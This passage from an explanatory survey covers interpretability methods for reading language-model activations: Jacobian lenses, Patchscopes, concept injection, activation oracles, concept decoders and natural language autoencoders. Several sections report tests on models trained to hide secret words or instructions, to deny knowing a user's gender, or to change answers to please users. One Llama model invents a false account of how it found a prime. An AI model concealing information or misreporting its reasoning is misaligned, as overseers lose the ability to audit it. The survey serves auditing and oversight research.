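This problem is worse in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. To fix this, the paper introduced the tuned lens, which uses a matrix and a constant trained for each layer to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the output well, but its reading of a layer may show only what the model will eventually output rather than what that layer holds.

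### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the skipped layers with a matrix that they measured instead of training. If we change the activation at position t very slightly, the final vectors at t and at every later position t′ shift slightly too. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives this shift for any small change. The team, at Anthropic, computed it at many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts and took the average:

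J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then reads an activation as

p = softmax(U · N(J(l) · h))

If J(l) leaves vectors unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the example above, suppose the later layers turn every vector (x, y) into (y, −x). Then J(l) is this rotation. It turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), so the J-lens gives "king".

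Averaging over many texts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses a concept in one text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a small push towards "spider" presumably makes "8" more likely. In other texts the same push would favour other words, and over a thousand texts these effects largely cancel. The effect that recurs is a slightly higher chance of saying "spider" itself, immediately or later in the text. Averaging over ten texts was already enough to beat both older lenses.

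Later positions matter because models retrieve information before they use it. Nanda gives the example of Michael Jordan in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic requested. A model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", even though the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a version of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only a little better than the logit lens.

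It is less obvious why an averaged Jacobian should differ from a trained linear predictor like the tuned lens. Let g be one of the model's outputs, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and g depended on nothing else, a result called Stein's lemma would give

average of ∂g/∂h = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(h) · (h − μ)

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of g from h, so the two approaches would agree. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this link to connect the J-lens to the optimal linear readout and works out the deviations from it. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the output also depends on other positions, so the two approaches can differ. Nanda's intuition is that a linear predictor learns which words tend to follow texts about basketball, while a Jacobian describes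 the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger the later processing that would produce those words.

The difference shows on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. From 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens gave "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it returned fragments such as "valea" before the 58% point.

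### What the J-lens recovers

To compare the lenses more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how often each lens ranked that word near the top. The J-lens did so most often on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and much larger on others, such as prompts containing a misspelt word.

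A word can appear in the list without influencing the answer, so the team also tested the effect of changing the activations. Each row of U · J(l) gives a direction for one token, so the J-lens can turn tokens into vectors as well as read activations as tokens. To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how much of each direction the activation contained, correcting for their overlap, and exchanged the two amounts. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

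Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude identifies the spider first and uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps would work at the same layers. When Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, they could not confirm this step, because swapping the answers always worked better. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy. They reproduced the results on translation and misspellings but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

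The J-lens can also recover concepts the model does not immediately need. In one example, Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and at the word "crookedly" the J-lens listed "orange" first over a range of layers. In the last few layers, the list switched to the next piece of the sentence.

J-lens directions make up only a small part of an activation, but they carry most of what Claude can report about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from prompts and split each one into a sum of up to 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The sum accounted for only 6 or 7% of the vector's variance. When they used the sum to change which sport or country Claude named, the new item reached the top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, rescaled to the same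 size.

A concept's absence from a J-lens list is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. Claude has to keep track of line length to break text at a consistent width, but no numbers appeared in the lists while it did so. They did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line. In another test, the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A concept's presence in the list therefore doesn't show that the task at hand depends on it.

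### Noise, long words and the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens lists are mostly unreadable, and even in the middle layers some make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers hold nothing that Claude could put into words or hold such content but the method fails to read it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to the averaging, since every position counts equally and some have very noisy Jacobians. Their J++ lens, announced in October 2026, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. With eight clusters, the new matrix is

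J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights are learned and mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also switched to a technique for computing the Jacobians that limits the build-up of errors, and they filtered out tokens that often appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more computation than before.

The weights do need labelled examples. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that these are prompts with a known hidden step. For example, answering "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" involves recognising that the organ is the heart. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens recovers such steps more reliably than the J-lens, but they had fitted it for a similar task.

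In a more independent test, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into a small Qwen model, extracted directions from the change in its weights, and decoded these with each lens. The J++ lens placed a word for the hidden behaviour among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. It ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. Results were mixed when they decoded differences between activations instead. The clearest independent evidence for the J++ lens therefore comes from decoding weight changes, although the lens was designed to read activations.

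All these lenses can name only concepts that have their own token. On a text about blackmail, the J-lens gave "black" and "ext", and a reader had to guess the concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it without using it, and the team averaged the activations at the point where the word would come next. This lens gave "blackmail" itself and worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone must choose the vocabulary in advance. Like a list of SAE labels, its output doesn't show how the concepts are related.

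### Asking the model to describe an activation

To get a phrase or sentence, researchers can have the model describe the activation. Two methods from 2024 did this without any training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (*Patchscopes*) record an activation from one text and insert it into a second prompt written to elicit a description.

For example, they ran Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, on "Diana, princess of Wales" and recorded the vector at "Wales" after a chosen layer. The second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions, such as Syria as a country in the Middle East, and ends with a placeholder, "x". As the model processes this prompt, the researchers replace the vector at "x" with the recorded one:

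h(l′, "x") ← h(l, "Wales")

The model then continues the pattern by describing whatever the vector represents. Given vectors from the first few layers, it described a country in the United Kingdom. With slightly later layers, it described the title of a princess, and by about the sixth layer it described Diana herself. The sequence shows the model combining several words into a representation of one person, which would be hard to follow in a list of tokens.

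The method can also fix some reasoning errors. A model may correctly answer separate questions about which company created a product and who runs that company, yet fail when one question combines the two. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the activation for the first part of such questions into the second part, which raised accuracy from about 20% to 50%.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao took a similar approach in *SelfIE*, working mainly with Llama 2. They inserted an activation into several placeholder positions of a message and had the model begin its reply as a summary of it. In a text-based game, the summaries contained much of the information about the game's state that trained probes could find, though nobody had trained the model to produce such summaries.

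The model's knowledge can get into these descriptions. If Vicuna adds Diana's dates of birth and death, the vector may have contained them, or it may only have identified her and the later layers supplied the dates. Gurnee and colleagues write that free-text methods can express phrases and relationships that the J-lens cannot, but take more compute and carry a greater risk of confabulation.

### Injecting a concept and asking whether the model notices

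Patchscopes and SelfIE present the activation to the model as part of a text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey instead asked Claude directly about its internal state. The experiment combines the forward and inverse maps in one model. Lindsey turned a word into a vector, added the vector to Claude's activations, and asked Claude to turn it back into a word.

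To make each concept vector, Lindsey gave Claude a prompt of the form "Tell me about oceans", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for many other words. In a separate conversation, Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial succeeded only if Claude reported an injected thought and named the right concept.

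According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical re-examination, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. That layer was around two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey recorded no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Claude usually missed weak injections, while very strong ones made its answers incoherent or filled them with the concept.

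One objection is that the reports don't require introspection, because a vector for "oceans" makes a model write about oceans whatever the question. Lindsey replies that Claude reported a thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a related argument that a concept vector has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected, so pushing a model towards oceans should not make it say that it has noticed something. A vector might also make the model say yes to everything, but Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no.

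These replies give more support to the claim that Claude detects an injection than to the claim that it identifies the concept. Once Claude has said that it notices a thought, it has to name one, and a push towards "oceans" would be enough to make it say that word. Gurnee and colleagues tested the naming separately. They injected a J-lens direction only while Claude read the user's message, and started its reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought. Claude named the right concept in most trials. With the direction for "lightning", it said "lightning" when it had to name the thought and not before. This rules out a constant push towards the word, but perhaps not a push that takes effect only where the sentence calls for a concept.

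Replications in open models confirm the gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect something unusual even when they could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained assistant role, so the ability seems to come largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

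Detection alone is of little use for reading activations, since the researcher already knows that the vector is there. The lenses return content, but only as tokens. Patchscopes, SelfIE and injection return sentences, but nothing in the model's training rewarded it for describing an inserted vector correctly, and it can give a plausible guess instead. Some of this weakness may come from a lack of training on the task. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment by Rivera and Africa (2026), in which a small amount of finetuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of concepts absent from the finetuning data, with no false positives.

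## Training a model to answer questions about activations (2024 to 2026)

Patchscopes and SelfIE insert a vector that is unlike anything in the model's training data and rely on the model to interpret it. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead finetuned a model to answer questions about activations, using questions with known answers. Later systems extended this to about a million training examples, and researchers tested whether the resulting models could uncover information that other models had been trained to conceal.

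### Where the questions and answers come from

Activations don't come with correct descriptions, so LatentQA started from text that should put known information into them. OpenAI's model o1 wrote instructions for an assistant, such as to talk like a pirate, and then wrote questions and answers about how an assistant with those instructions behaves. In one pair, the question is about the assistant's tone and the answer is "Formal and professional".

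The researchers run the target model on a conversation that includes the instruction and record the activations at one layer. They insert these into the first layer of a second copy of the model, the decoder, which also receives the question but never the conversation. Training then adjusts the decoder to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, q, H)

Here q is the question, H is the set of recorded activations, and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the correct answer. This is the usual loss for training a language model to continue text, except that part of the input is activations. Researchers train models to answer questions about images in much the same way.

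If H always included the instruction's activations, the decoder could learn just to recover the instruction's words, so in some examples the team supplies only the activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. The message may be an ordinary question whose activations contain information about pirates only because attention heads moved it there from the instruction. Even then, the answer comes from text that the target model has read.

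### Inserting activations into a prompt

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a much broader mixture of tasks and tested them on problems quite unlike their training. An activation oracle is a finetuned copy of the target model that accepts activations alongside ordinary text. To ask about three activations recorded at layer 18 during a film review, one would write

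Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The first three question marks are placeholders, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the vector h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation and ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. This is an activation addition with the coefficient ‖h‖/‖v‖, used here for reading instead of steering. If h has length 20 and v has length 80, the formula multiplies v by a quarter, so both parts of the sum have length 20. The oracle can therefore accept vectors of very different sizes, including differences between activations and SAE features, without anyone adjusting a coefficient. If h and v are at right angles, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

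LatentQA replaced the vector at each placeholder with the activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, training made the placeholder vectors grow before the injection point, by a factor of 20 after the first layer and 100,000 after the second. Adding the activation to the existing vector fixed the problem.

Finetuning may not need to change the model much. For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the oracle's LoRA adds about 175 million parameters. *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes an experiment that replaced these with two trained steering vectors per layer, about 295,000 numbers in total. The results were much better than the experimenter expected. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used an even smaller adapter, with only a few thousand numbers, to make a model's descriptions of its own activations more reliable. The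 adapter was trained on vectors paired with known descriptions. Both results suggest that the model can already interpret inserted vectors to some extent, and that training mainly teaches it to use this ability.

### A million training examples

Karvonen and colleagues combined three kinds of data.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | LatentQA |
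| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Neighbouring text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after these activations? | The text itself |

The last task requires no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from any collection of text. The oracle never has to predict the tokens at which the activations were recorded. In half of these examples, it receives only one activation.

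The full mixture contains about 65 million tokens. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the Qwen model, and 90 processor-hours for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The team also trained oracles for Gemma 2 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Variety helped as well as quantity, since devoting 60% of the examples to neighbouring text improved most scores over using only instructions and classification, even when the total was limited to 400,000 examples.

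### Finding secrets and differences between models

The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 had each learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. Karvonen and colleagues told each model to state the word, recorded its activations, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens.

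In another test, Llama had learned to follow extra instructions without revealing them. Each instruction was encoded in base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits. The oracle recovered the hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best internal method. A third group of models had learned to assume that the user was male or female while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle named the right gender 97% of the time.

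The oracle needed only one question per test, while the earlier methods used procedures tuned for each task. One of the strongest competing methods uses no activations. It has the model itself continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat these methods on two of the three tasks.

The team also used oracles to compare a finetuned model with its original. They finetuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They then gave each finetuned model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. The oracle received the differences at the first ten tokens and had to describe "what is happening in this text". Its training had included neither such differences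 nor any activations from a finetuned model.

An AI agent read ten of the oracle's answers, questioned both models, and guessed what the finetuning had been about. Its guesses scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as when it used an existing method that required tuning for each model. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but missed that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models gave noticeably harmful answers on other subjects, so higher scores may not have been possible.

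### Recovering the text, or answering from memory

A reader model can answer a question correctly without learning anything about the target model's thinking. It may recover the input text from the activations, which is called text inversion, and answer from that text. Since the reader is itself a language model, it may also answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information "privileged" if one can get it from a model's internal states but not by reading the model's input or asking the model questions.

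They began with factual questions that earlier studies, including LatentQA, had used to test readers. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. The team compared three ways of answering. A LatentQA reader received the activations, an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 received the original text, and another received text reconstructed from the activations. The team had trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to turn activations back into the words that produced them. The table shows the share of correct answers.

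| Question | Activations | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

This shows that text inversion would be enough to match the LatentQA reader's score, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the reader does anything more. It doesn't prove that the reader works by text inversion.

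A fairer test needs facts that the target model has learned but the reader hasn't. For the PersonaQA dataset, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and finetuned target models on biographies of these people. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, and the reader got 72% of the countries right. But a model given only the text got 36%, so one can partly guess the answers from the names. When the team shuffled the attributes among the people, the reader's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. In a third version, with made-up countries and foods, the reader got every question wrong.

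The researchers also reversed the test, giving the made-up facts to the reader instead of the target. A faithful reader should not have found these facts in the target's activations, but the reader still produced them in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses among a small number of possible values, but the result shows that a reader's own knowledge can easily be mistaken for the target's.

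Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles averaged about 14% on the open models, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores may be low because the activations don't contain the facts. The finetuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Also, nothing in the text "My name is Maria Silva" particularly requires a model to retrieve her favourite food.

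Taboo is stronger evidence against the objection about text inversion, because the secret word isn't in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt would not reveal it. The encoded instructions are less convincing evidence because they appear in the input in disguised form.

### Tests on ordinary reasoning

But models with a secret trained into them may be unusually easy to read. So Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on ordinary behaviour, mostly in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. About half of the answers were so vague that they could hardly be wrong, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but absurd. While the model was calculating how many ice cubes would remain in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering the number of eggs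 laid by two hens.

The team designed three tests in which the nearby text would not help.

In the first, Qwen3 was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out its reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer. It repeatedly predicted 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

In the second test, the oracle had to detect when the model had changed its answer to please the user. Given the whole reply, it reached an AUROC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but the team measured this on the probe's own training data, so the comparison is biased in the probe's favor.

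The third test used pairs of problems, one complete and one with information missing. For instance, one problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, while its partner gives only the area. The researchers ran the model on the incomplete problem but inserted a passage from the model's solution to the complete one, such as "That means we only need to". The passage's tokens were identical in both cases, but the context differed. The oracle gave the same verdict about missing information in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. This is strong evidence that the oracle relied on the tokens, provided that the model's activations at those points reflected that information was missing. A probe that could tell the two cases apart would have confirmed that they did.

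In a related experiment, the team edited the model's earlier reasoning so that it would reconsider its answer for a different reason. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all 8, the new explanation repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations the oracle had received.

The oracle's own knowledge also interfered with its answers about the target model. Qwen3 withholds facts about some subjects that are sensitive in China, so the team asked the oracle whether the target was hiding anything. On the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle reported censorship in two of three attempts with activations and in all three without them. Its training seems to have weakened its own tendency to censor, so its answers were useless as evidence about the target.

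Oracles could detect weak steering vectors. The team added a "pirate" vector to the model at a coefficient of 0.15, which left its reply to a question about its day almost unchanged. A language model that read only the generated text detected no change, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". At 0.5, the model openly talked like a pirate. The post quotes individual answers but gives no detection rate, so it is unclear how reliably oracles do this.

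This result also weakens the evidence from Taboo. Jakkli and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that narrow finetuning adds something like a constant steering vector to a model's activations. If so, the secret word would be present throughout the activations and easy for an oracle to detect, unlike a thought that comes up once during a calculation. The Taboo models' training data was 90% ordinary chat, to make such traces less obvious, but they may remain.

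In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle can also learn not to read traces that stay constant in its training activations. They trained new Taboo models from Qwen3, with secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", and recorded activations from the models' replies. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3 named the secret word 94% of the time for models that gave helpful hints. They then trained oracles on the Taboo models, expecting these oracles to become specialists. An oracle trained on a model with a different secret word than the model being tested scored 71%, and one trained on a model with the same word scored only 35%.

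A probe could still find the missing word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received the information but did not include it in its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training example, whatever the question. An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspicious model might therefore teach it to ignore what the audit is meant to find.

### Better training and AObench

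Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), a group that included both Karvonen and Nanda, then tried to fix the problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They suspected that LatentQA's questions encouraged the model to guess or answer vaguely, because the activations often don't contain the answers. They made four changes.

1. They replaced LatentQA with questions about the model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.
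2. For predicting neighbouring text, they used reasoning written by the target model instead of web pages.
3. They gave the oracle activations from five consecutive layers, around 60 to 70% of the way through the model, instead of one.
4. They doubled the strength of the injection, so that h′ = h + 2‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests that includes Taboo and versions of the arithmetic, sycophancy and missing-information tests. Another test gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers change. On a scale where 0 means chance, the original training method scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all four changes together raised it to 0.435.

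Answers became more specific, and the specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. At first, the new questions also led to more false claims, probably because a specific answer is easier to get wrong. The later changes reduced false claims, and the score for avoiding them rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Even so, Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

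They also argue that earlier tests made oracles look worse than they were. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to almost everything. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had useful information that was missing from its written answers. This result only partly answers Jakkli and colleagues, who had also reported an AUROC, so the two teams' tasks or scoring must have differed in other ways. Some newer studies avoid relying on the written answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use, then compares the scores for the two answers. It also asks the question with the options in both orders, to cancel any preference for the last option.

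The number of activations matters too. When asked why a model was about to reconsider, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than an ordinary Qwen3 given the full text. More recent oracles receive even more of the target's activations. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, takes activations from every layer of the target and inserts each into the corresponding layer of the oracle.

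One can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In about a fifth of cases, at least eight of ten answers agreed, and 94.3% of those cases were right. Agreement is less helpful when an oracle makes the same mistake every time, as with the arithmetic problems.

When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for particular detection tasks, the oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. The team also trained a model on the same tasks using the full preceding text instead of activations. In an early run, this model performed about as well as the oracle, but the team was too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds, oracles would offer little advantage for monitoring a model whose text one can read. They could still show what a particular activation contains,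 which the text alone cannot, and a single oracle can answer questions that nobody has trained a probe to answer.

### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it was based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by combining a reader with a sparse dictionary like an SAE's. The team was at the research organisation Transluce and included Steinhardt from the LatentQA project.

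An encoder first compares the activation a with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 highest scores. It then turns these back into a vector:

a′ = E · TopK(W a + b)

W and b play the same role as in an SAE, TopK sets all but the 16 largest entries to zero, and E holds the vectors that represent the concepts to the decoder. The decoder is a finetuned copy of the target model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It receives a′ and a question, but not a. Since the encoder doesn't receive the question, the 16 concepts it selects have to be useful for many possible questions.

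This encoder learns by helping a decoder predict text, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary by reconstructing activations. Training uses web passages split into three pieces of 16 tokens each. The target model reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The encoder and decoder train together on 72 million tokens. The encoder is then frozen, and the decoder is finetuned on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

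Although this finetuning left out questions about a user's age or gender, the decoder answered them about as well as a LatentQA reader that received whole activations. The decoder did poorly with a fixed SAE as the encoder, so training the encoder and decoder together seems important.

The limit of 16 concepts hurt performance more on harder tasks. In one, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder often reported the hint, but it did best when the researchers removed the encoder and gave it the full activations. The LatentQA reader was a close second. The hint was also in Llama's input, so a decoder could find it by text inversion alone.

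A test without this problem used 58 of the concepts that Lindsey had injected into Claude. The researchers added each concept's vector to Llama's activations for the message "Hi." and asked what it was thinking about. The decoder named the concept much more often than the LatentQA reader or Llama itself. But when they looked only at the labels of the most active dictionary entries, an ordinary SAE gave more directly relevant labels. Training a dictionary to predict text doesn't seem to make its entries easier to interpret. With little training data, the entries of a dictionary trained this way were more interpretable than an SAE's, but SAEs with 50 active features overtook it as the data grew.

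The advantage of the dictionary is that a person can check the decoder's answers against the active concepts. For example, when Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites concern for the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label about legal contexts and responsibility. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the label also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too, and because the decoder's answer depends on the same concepts used to check it.

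A second case has better support. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's answers were that the model was thinking about times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, which is evidence from an intervention that dates contribute to it.

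## Natural language autoencoders: training both directions together (2026)

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so researchers can train them only on information they already have. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns mainly from the activations themselves. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in words. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, so training doesn't require anyone to know the correct description.

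Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published this method in May 2026 and applied it to several Claude models. They note that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design, called a Consistency Lens, in 2023. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method and tested it on a small open model.

### What the reward favours

The verbalizer is an inverse map and the reconstructor is a forward map. If the verbalizer turns activation h into description z, and the reconstructor R turns z into ĥ = R(z), training tries to reduce

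loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A made-up example with four activations in two dimensions shows how this works.

wedding dress = (1, 0)        wedding cake = (0.8, 0.6)

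cargo ship = (−1, 0)        container port = (−0.8, −0.6)

Their average is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the verbalizer writes only "weddings" or "shipping", the reconstructor's best guess for "weddings" is halfway between the two wedding activations, at (0.9, 0.3). This guess differs from each of them by 0.1 in one entry and 0.3 in the other, a squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. The error is the same for shipping, so the FVE is 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9. If the verbalizer described all four as "some text", the FVE would be 0, and if it named each subject exactly, the FVE could reach 1. The reward therefore favours details that distinguish one activation from another.

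But a description can earn a high reward even if its details are false. If the verbalizer consistently wrote "shipping" for the wedding activations and "weddings" for the others, the reconstructor could learn the swapped meanings, and the FVE would still be 0.9. Random strings of letters would work equally well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this loss makes descriptions readable or connects their meaning to the activation. That connection has to come from how the two models are initialized and from limits on how far training can move them from that starting point.

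### Chalnev's small-scale test

Chalnev trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor for the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both were finetuned copies of Qwen3. The verbalizer first learned from about 50,000 examples like those used for activation oracles. Both models then trained on reconstruction for 4,000 steps, with descriptions of up to 128 tokens.

The cosine between original and rebuilt activations reached about 0.8. This sounds high, but its meaning depends on how much the activations vary. For vectors of length 1,

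‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 × (1 − cosine)

so a cosine of 0.8 is a squared error of 0.4. If the average squared distance from the mean is 1, the FVE is 0.6. If the activations share a large common part and that distance is only 0.5, the FVE is 0.2.

Chalnev then tested whether a description could identify its activation. For each of 1,000 activations, Chalnev generated a description, rebuilt a vector from it, and found the closest of the 1,000 originals. The closest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that converting activations to text and back worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the result the earliest evidence that training on reconstruction can produce text that identifies an activation without describing it.

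For example, in a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description of the activation at "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects are wrong, but the description is still enough to find the right activation if few others in the pool involve a girl giving away countable objects.

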